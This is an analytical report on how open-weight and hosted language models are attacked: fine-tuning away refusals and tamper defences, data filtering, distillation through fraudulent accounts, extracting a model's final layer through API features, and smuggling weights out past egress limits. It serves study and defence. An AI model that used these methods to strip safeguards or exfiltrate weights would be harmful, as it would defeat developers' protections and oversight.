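*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test, which assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. At $4 an hour, $1 million buys 250,000 hours on an H100, about 12% of the hours OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. This attacker is far better equipped than the people who strip a model's refusals for $200.

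OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more likely. The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to near zero while preserving its general abilities. It then tried to improve the model's biology skills by having it practise answering specialist questions and searching the web. For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find hidden text.

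The team compared the results with those of o3, a leading closed model of the time. In the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a hosted model. It also tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which anyone could already download.

Fine-tuning made gpt-oss clearly better at the biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower than o3 on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. It answered written questions well but was far worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

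The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

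OpenAI based its release decision on two questions. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, a threshold in the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level, so OpenAI published the original weights and kept the altered ones private.

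The comparison with other open models was cautious in that it probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, since Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They also did not try training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

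Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of comparing a new open model with what is already available. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass the test while the total danger keeps growing. They therefore recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute level of risk.

The finding applies to one model in August 2025. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent a month earlier and was already treating it as High in biology. Open models have since improved a great deal, so the same test could easily turn out differently on a current one. But as of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

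### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

A developer who wants a safer open model can suppress dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it. Refusal training leaves that knowledge intact. Unlearning methods try to disrupt it, for example by scrambling the model's internal activity when it processes text on the subject, but they usually leave much of the knowledge in the weights.

An attacker's training examples therefore don't have to contain dangerous information, because they only have to get the model to use the knowledge it already has. Restoring the ability can take much less training than teaching it from scratch.

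The alternative is to keep the knowledge out of the model by removing the relevant texts before pretraining, the long first stage of training. Someone who copies the weights can undo the developer's changes to them, but has to find any facts the model never learned elsewhere and teach them to it. That is why only this approach offers much hope of protecting a copied model, though it doesn't make such teaching impossible.

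### Why trained-in resistance fails

For several years researchers tried to make suppression permanent. One approach, used by a well-known defence called TAR, simulates an attacker during training. Software repeatedly fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, checks the damage and adjusts the weights to make the next attack less effective. Another defence, RepNoise, pushes the model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise, leaving less information for an attacker to recover through fine-tuning.

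Both seemed to work in their developers' own tests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then repeated the attacks with small changes, such as a different random starting point, training program or dataset, and often reached the opposite conclusion. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if the attacker simply trains for longer.

The researchers surveyed 15 defences and tested six of them on four open-weight chat models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Some defences aim to stop the model learning harmful behaviour, while others aim to make it collapse during an attack, so that the attacker is left with a harmful but useless model. The researchers fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights, and repeated this at three training speeds. An automated judge scored the usefulness of the models'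 answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1.

All 72 runs on protected models made the model more harmful, by 0.372 points on average. For Llama 3.1 at the fastest setting, the defences made almost no difference, with the six protected models finishing between 0.515 and 0.527 and an unprotected one reaching 0.528.

The one clear exception was a defence called VAA, which kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness score below 0.07 throughout. But the protected model was much less capable even before the attack, scoring 42.5% on general tests compared with 66.4% for the unprotected version. In some other runs the attack damaged the model's abilities as well as its safeguards, so a high harmfulness score did not always mean the attacker had gained a useful tool. Each run used a single random starting point. Even three passes through 9,000 examples is a modest attack, and a longer one might have defeated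 VAA too.

A developer has to choose a defence before releasing the model, while an attacker can study the released weights and then decide how much to spend. A defence that survives 100 fine-tuning steps offers little protection if 1,000 steps cost only a few dollars more. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" therefore means little without the number of steps, the data and the settings the testers used.

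Developers often report that these defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that in tests by other people, the most any defence withstood was several hundred fine-tuning steps. Attackers may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that methods without fine-tuning raised attackers' success against TAR and a similar defence from below 10% to between 16% and 97%, because the models still contained the harmful knowledge.

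*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which trains against stronger simulated attackers, and reports that PATCHER's lead over other methods held steady as the attack grew longer. This is encouraging, but PATCHER could keep that lead and still become less effective with every step of the attack.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

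In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training data, aiming for models that knew little about those subjects but were otherwise normal. For safety, they tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on neighbouring subjects that experts consider a reasonable stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

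The filter had two stages. In the first, software searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small language model read the remaining documents and judged whether they were actually about the unwanted subjects. This let the team keep, for example, a harmless news story that mentioned several diseases. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

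The team also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist caught. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training data, including many harmless ones. The team accepted this loss because they were more worried about missing dangerous text.

Deep Ignorance then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The models had the same design, so any large difference between them probably came from the filtering.

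The models' knowledge was hard to measure because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also created a version in which the model judged each answer separately, without comparing it to the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

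Next the researchers attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences applied after training could withstand. This was the longest attack the team ran, and the models may have learned some of the removed material by the end. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same result as the amount of training needed to recover the lost knowledge.

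A separate test showed the difference between suppressed and missing knowledge. The team fine-tuned its models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking, a suppression method that disrupts a model's internal activity on unwanted subjects, quickly stopped working. The filtered models showed no more knowledge of biological threats than before, because the text contained no information about them.

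Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about the text they were given. A copy connected to a search engine could find such texts itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model, which limits the extra danger. But a model that can find, explain and combine scattered papers may still save an unskilled person a lot of time.

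Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the supplied summaries. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information. The team also tried training models on deliberately false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to replace than missing information would be to add. This did not clearly work better than filtering, and it sometimes raised the models' scores.

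### How much protection is 10,000 steps?

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier defences, but not much for a serious attacker. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the tokens each model was trained on. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack takes about 10 hours on a single high-end GPU and costs roughly $50. O'Brien and colleagues agree that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

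Deep Ignorance argues that finding suitable data may be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing. WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, even though the material was fairly harmless. Data on real weapons would be harder to obtain, and an attacker would need enough expertise to tell good sources from bad. This is plausible, but the paper did not measure how much an attacker could achieve with worse data. A government with its own biologists would also be much less constrained than a lone amateur.

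OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that a weak filter may do very little. The company roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in the model's training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After removing both models' refusals, they found no clear difference in biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half of the material can still learn a great deal from it.

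### Attempts to extend and break the result

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the useful parts of an article containing a dangerous passage. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights.

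The effect grew with the size of the model. At the largest size, a model trained without the medical tokens needed about 7,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one to reach the same level in medicine. Removing whole documents raised the requirement only about 30 times. These figures describe learning from the filtered data, but an attacker would fine-tune on medical texts directly. Against that attack the advantage was much smaller. Document filtering withstood 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a leading unlearning method, and token removal withstood 13 times as many. *Deep Ignorance* reported a tenfold advantage, well above the 1.5 found here for document filtering, though the two studies used different models, subjects and rival defences.

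In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained the model to become worse at the unwanted subject at intervals during pretraining. Their largest reported gain was for a model with 1 billion weights. An attacker needed more than 20 times as many medical tokens as with filtering alone to bring it up to the level of an unfiltered model. If the method works as well on large models, it could make an attack considerably more expensive. But 20 times $50 is still only $1,000, so the method would mainly help where data is scarce.

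Maiwald and colleagues got less favourable results with protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins instead of words. Developers often publish these models' weights, and some leave out viral data as a precaution. The team trained models of up to 3 billion weights without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave, with little effect on other proteins, and the gap was wider for larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for no more than about $80, even in the largest model. The missing proteins came from a widely used scientific database, so getting the data was not an obstacle, though O'Brien and colleagues hope it will be one for weapons knowledge.

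The two groups disagree about how resistance changes with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that bigger models needed more fine-tuning relative to their original training, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed less. Neither group trained a model close to the size of today's leading ones, so their trends are a poor guide to how a filtered model with a trillion weights would behave.

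The most direct challenge to *Deep Ignorance* comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that a model's ignorance does not show how fast it will learn. Their simplest example is a model with a single weight, *a*, which multiplies its input *x* by *a*. The input is always 1 or −1, and the right answer is *x* itself. With *a* = 0 the model always outputs 0, so its output gives no information about the right answer. Its error is

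½(*a* − 1)²

The model is completely ignorant at *a* = 0, but the slope of this curve there is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1. The model then answers every question correctly.

A similar problem can arise in real models, though they are far more complicated. An attacker can rewrite some of a model's weights so that it gives the same answers as before but learns at a different speed. Rosati and colleagues did this to the published *Deep Ignorance* models. After 293 training steps, the original filtered model answered 58.5% of its training examples correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. Rewriting the filtered model's weights raised its score to 69.3%. The researchers could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any of its knowledge.

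Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance once this trick is taken into account, but their evidence doesn't fully support that. The attacks were short, with three runs for each setting. They also compared an accelerated filtered model with an unfiltered one in its original form, while a sensible attacker would accelerate whichever model they had. On questions that the models had not trained on, the accelerated filtered model still scored lower, at 54% against 60%. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that filtering can be useful. They do show that the 10,000-step result is not a guarantee, because a cleverer attacker may need fewer steps.

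### What this means for a stolen model

Filtering works best when the developer doesn't need the model to have the removed knowledge. Few customers need a chatbot that understands how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so removing that material barely reduces the model's value. But much of a leading model's value comes from abilities that are also dangerous. Defenders want Anthropic's Mythos because it is good at finding software vulnerabilities, and the same skill makes it dangerous. A version without that skill would be less dangerous if stolen, but there would be little reason to build it.

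Hacking ability is also difficult to remove by filtering training data because it depends heavily on general skills. A model has to understand programs, use tools and carry out long plans, and it learns these skills from the same material that makes it a good programmer. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that gpt-oss failed at hacking largely because it was a weak agent, not because it lacked specialist facts. Casper and colleagues list harmful abilities closely tied to beneficial ones, such as offensive hacking, among the unsolved problems for data filtering.

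Filtering also doesn't reliably change how a model behaves. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the models trained on the rest were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents. They suspect it doesn't work for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can develop without reading any particular document.

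A thief may also obtain a more dangerous version than the public sees. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A stolen copy would lack any safeguards that ran on the companies' servers. Developers also make versions without refusals for testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and o3, and someone who stole one of those would not need to remove any refusals.

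Some researchers hope to concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small part of a model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. The developer could give trusted customers the complete version and everyone else the reduced one. This might make an open release safer, but a thief would want the complete version, which would still exist on a server.

O'Brien and colleagues briefly mention another option for a company that runs its own models. It could train a model without the hazardous facts and keep those facts in a separate database that the model can access only for trusted users. The model's ability to use information in its prompt, a weakness in an open release, would then be an advantage. Someone who stole only the weights would not get the database. This could work for facts about pathogens, but not for programming skill, which a company cannot store separately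 from the model.

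## Copying a model's behaviour through its outputs

A company can often acquire some of a rival model's abilities without access to its files. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. The Stanford team that made Alpaca trained it this way in 2023, using answers from an OpenAI model. By 2026, the US and Chinese governments were in dispute over distillation. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of depending on it, and China replied that American companies do the same.

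### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer starts with a base model as the student, either its own or an open-weight one. It writes prompts on the subjects it cares about, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then removes the bad answers, for example by running any code they contain to check that it works, and fine-tunes the student on the rest.

The training goes through each answer one token at a time. The student reads the prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, then gives every possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that the teacher actually wrote, the student's error is

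−ln *p*

A probability of 10% gives an error of 2.30, and a probability of 50% gives 0.69. Software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the error, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. With enough examples, the student also becomes more likely to match the teacher on new prompts of a similar kind.

The datasets used to copy a model's behaviour can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters the attraction was getting repeated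 use out of one expensive query.

Besides giving finished answers, a teacher can invent practice tasks, or grade the student's attempts so that software can reward the better ones. Its written reasoning is especially valuable. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, compared with 71.8% for a student trained on summaries of that reasoning. This comparison doesn't measure how much either student gained from distillation overall.

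### How an imitation differs from an exact copy

| | Exact copy of the weights | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| What the copyist needs | The files and hardware to run them | A base model, the teacher's answers and hardware for training |
| Abilities | All of the original's | Those the prompts drew out, as far as the student could learn them |
| Refusals | The original's, until the holder removes them | Whatever the student picks up or its developer adds |
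| Size | The original's, unless the holder alters it | Whatever the developer chooses, often smaller |
| Operator's control | None | The operator can block requests while the developer is still collecting answers |

The most important difference is in abilities. A developer who asks only programming questions gets a student that programs more like the teacher, but the student's knowledge of medicine still comes mainly from its own base model. Even in programming, the answers cover only the situations the developer asked about. A weak student may also copy the form of an expert answer without being able to work one out. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

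### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it said the companies had used resellers who spread requests over many accounts.

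Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

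The links to named staff would be strong evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it used the announcement to argue for limits on chip exports that it already supported. Similar complaints from other companies support its account. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks that February, and Google cited one that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

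DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about three times as many as the Stanford team used for Alpaca. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million, whereas developers train leading models on trillions. That is enough to improve particular skills, but too little to have supplied most of a DeepSeek model's knowledge. At the same length, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 26 billion tokens, which is a very large amount of fine-tuning data.

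### The advisory of September 2026

The US government took up the complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had warned that distillation let foreign companies release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

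On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

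The advisory lists the models each company allegedly used and the skills it wanted from them. For example, the agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also dispute DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of acquiring distilled data.

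This is more specific than the April warning, but parts of it are careless. The list for DeepSeek is supposed to cover late 2024 to mid-2025 and the training of V3 and R1, but it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but in that case the agencies' dates are wrong. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to download and adapt. These mistakes don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to be cautious about details that nobody outside the agencies can check.

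Anthropic published more allegations the same month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi, which was not in the agencies' advisory. ThePrint reported that the largest campaign came from operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba.

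### China's reply and the question of theft

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions from the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a neutral and common technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese firms. Much of this does not address the complaint from the US agencies and Anthropic, which is about false accounts and broken terms of use. The agencies also call distillation legitimate,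 and Anthropic distils its own models to make cheaper ones. The ministry answered the complaint itself only by calling the accusations groundless.

Chinese officials were more flexible in private. AsiaOne reported that at meetings in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting against distillation when it amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

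It is hard to say when distillation becomes theft, a question Fortune (2026) raised about the February accusations. Distillation is not illegal in itself. A company probably cannot claim copyright in its model's answers, because no human wrote them. It can instead rely on its contract with the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. Such a contract is much harder to enforce against a foreign company that bought access under another name.

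American laboratories also trained their models on other people's work, often without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Authors complain that AI companies used their writing to build a product that competes with them, and Anthropic now makes a very similar complaint about its rivals. The similarity weakens Anthropic's claim to special sympathy, but it does not excuse the use of fraudulent accounts or affect whether the new models are safe.

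### What happened when access tightened

In October Anthropic announced that it had made distillation much harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. The company restricted access to Claude's reasoning, used software to recognise attempts to extract it, imposed tighter limits on accounts that kept trying, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which totalled trillions of tokens.

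Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. This is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company described the evidence as early. The estimate covers only reasoning tokens. A distiller could still collect ordinary answers or move to a competitor's less protected model.

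Defences against distillation can also harm honest customers. Anthropic says its software wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand, but the company charges for blocked requests. The US agencies recommended subtly altering a model's answers when a company suspects distillation. This is more troubling, because a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers without knowing it.

The US government had taken no comparable action against the Chinese companies by mid-October. Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. A new rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad took effect on 19 November.

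A week later, both kinds of pressure seemed to be working. Z.AI had delayed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights that it had planned to release in November. A person familiar with the project blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

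This is some of the best public evidence that distillation matters, because blocking an unimportant source of data would not delay a company's main product. But it comes from one anonymous person, who said the safeguards were only part of the cause. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights, on 23 November. The company says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times its size. The improvement may come from real engineering, but GLM-5.4 builds on an earlier model that could itself contain distilled skills.

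US officials believe that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better algorithms, data, engineering and model design. A fair test would be to train the same base model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results. Neither the advisory nor Anthropic's February post includes such a test. The agencies infer that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development from its scale and sophistication, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how well they would have done without it. On present evidence, distillation probably saved them considerable time and money, but the claim that it explains most of their progress is unproven.

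### When outputs reveal actual weights

Distillation gives the student new weights, but in one known case a large hosted model's answers revealed some of its own weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models by sending paid requests.

Just before a model chooses a token, its calculations have produced a list of *h* numbers, which researchers call the hidden state. The length of this list, *h*, is the model's hidden width. The final layer is a matrix W with *h* columns and one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the hidden state *g* gives each token a score *z*, and higher scores become higher probabilities:

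*z* = W*g*

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. The smallest LLaMA model has a hidden width of 4,096 and computes a score for each of its 32,000 tokens from those 4,096 numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

A tiny model shows how output scores can reveal a model's hidden width. Suppose it has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of 2, and its final layer turns the hidden state (*a*, *b*) into the scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. An outsider might see the scores (1, 2, 3), then (4, 1, 5), then (2, 5, 7). Because the third score is always the sum of the first two, every possible list of scores lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. A plane has two dimensions, so the outsider learns that the hidden width is 2.

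The same reasoning works for a large model. Once someone has collected more than *h* lists of scores, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition counts the independent directions, and that count is the hidden width. The directions themselves reveal W, except for an unknown change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix G,

W*g* = (WG)(G⁻¹*g*)

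so W and WG can produce identical scores, and no amount of questioning can tell them apart.

OpenAI's service showed customers the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let them raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined these two features over millions of requests to rebuild the complete lists of scores.

Recovering the final layer cost $4 for a model called ada and $12 for one called babbage. Finding only their hidden widths, 1,024 and 2,048, cost $1 and $2. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering those models' final layers would have cost $2,000 and $8,000, but they did not try. OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed the widths, and the researchers deleted the attack data afterwards.

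OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other fixes, Carlini and colleagues proposed stopping customers from using the two features in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. They also proposed adding a little random noise to the scores, though this would make them less useful to customers who need accurate ones.

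The final layer is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA, it has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2% of the total. In the largest, it is about 0.4%. The layers below are much harder to recover because they contain nonlinear functions, which break the linear pattern that revealed the final layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover layers beyond the final one.

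A model's outputs may not uniquely determine the weights in its deeper layers. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model and found 1,792 independent ways to change a matrix of 2,048 weights in the second-to-last layer without affecting any output. This explains why nobody can recover the original weights from the outputs. A thief wouldn't need them, though, because any weights that always produced the same outputs would be just as useful. The greater difficulty is that nobody has shown how to calculate such weights for a large language model.

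### Do safeguards carry over to the student?

A student model learns to refuse only if it is trained to. If a developer collects answers about programming, the data will contain few refusals, and the developer can delete any that appear. The teacher's server-side safeguards do not carry over to the student. Anthropic therefore argued in February that distilled models were unlikely to keep its protections and that dangerous abilities could spread "with many protections stripped out entirely".

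This warning about what the student inherits is reasonable, but the student's developer can add its own safeguards. For example, GLM-5.3, from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), had restrictions that researchers could remove. By October Anthropic was complaining more cautiously that companies had released distilled models without "proportionally robust safeguards". Its example was Z.AI, which it accused of distilling the hacking skills of leading American models.

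The developer can also train the new model to follow restrictions that the teacher never had. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects.

The teacher's refusals still offer some protection, because they limit what the student can learn. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the student gets no explanation from Claude to train on. The protection is weaker for hacking, which depends largely on ordinary programming skill that the student can learn from answers the teacher does give. Someone who steals the weights gets the suppressed knowledge too and can remove the refusals.

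### Does distillation make theft unnecessary?

Distillation has clear advantages over stealing weights for a company that wants a competitive product. The technique is lawful, requires no break-in, and can produce a student model small enough to run cheaply. A company with a good base model and its own engineers may see little reason to risk theft. Most criminals have neither, but they can download an open-weight model instead of distilling or stealing one.

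Distillation is a poor substitute for stealing the weights if someone wants the full abilities of one particular model. A distiller can query only the models it can access, and Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. In its September report, Anthropic found only one distillation case involving models of the Fable or Mythos class. A government that stole the weights of such a model would have all of the model's abilities once it had the hardware to run it, and the developer could not cut off the government's access.

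A stolen copy would also be the ideal source of training data for another model. A hosted model normally returns only the tokens it generates, and operators increasingly hide its reasoning. Someone with the files can read all the reasoning and see the probability of every possible token at every step. For a model with the vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, that is 201,088 probabilities per step, where a customer would see a single token. The thief could use this information to train a smaller model that runs on cheap machines, and wouldn't need accounts that the operator could ban.

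Blocking distillation may therefore make theft more tempting, because a rival that can no longer buy enough of a model's answers has more to gain from taking its weights. The new chip rule adds to the temptation, because a stolen model is already trained, and a company short of computing power would struggle to do that training itself.

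## Stealing weights over the network: a calculation and a defence

A thief who wants an exact copy of a leading model has to get a very large file out of the operator's data centre. A model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 3.6 TB, which an unrestricted 10-gigabit-per-second link could send out in 48 minutes. An operator can cap egress, the data that leaves a server or data centre over the network.

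In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt argued for such caps in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Most of the data that people want to protect, such as a dissident's emails or a company's source code, fits in small files, so a limit on uploads does little to protect it. Model weights are large enough for a limit to matter. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "egress bandwidth controls" among the measures protecting its weights from thieves who do not work for a state.

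The cap cannot be zero, because the servers have to send customers their answers. An intruder could try to smuggle the weights out inside those answers, a little at a time. None of the known leaks happened this way, but researchers have calculated how long such a theft would take and tested a way to detect it.

### How long a theft would take

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an intruder already controls a server running the model and can read the weights there. The operator blocks any outgoing traffic that does not look like an answer, so the thief hides pieces of the weights in answers to accounts that the thief controls. The number of days this takes is

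T = M*c* / (EN*s*)

- M is the size of the model in bits.
- *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression.
- E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts the thief uses each day.
- *s* is the share of those bits that can carry stolen data.

The top of the fraction is the amount the thief has to move, and the bottom is the amount that gets out each day. The operator has the same probability *p* of noticing the theft on any given day. The thief has to escape notice on every one of the T days, so the chance of success is

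(1 − *p*)^T

Brown and colleagues based their figures loosely on OpenAI's GPT-4. They assume 1.8 trillion weights, which makes M = 2.88 × 10¹³. The thief controls 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily users and can use a tenth of the output, and the operator has a 0.1% chance per day of noticing. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, E is 240,000 bits. The thief then collects

240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day

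or about 600 MB. The uncompressed model would take 6,000 days, more than 16 years, and the thief would have a 0.25% chance of finishing unnoticed. If the thief first shrank the model to 1/32 of its size, the theft would take about 188 days and succeed 83% of the time.

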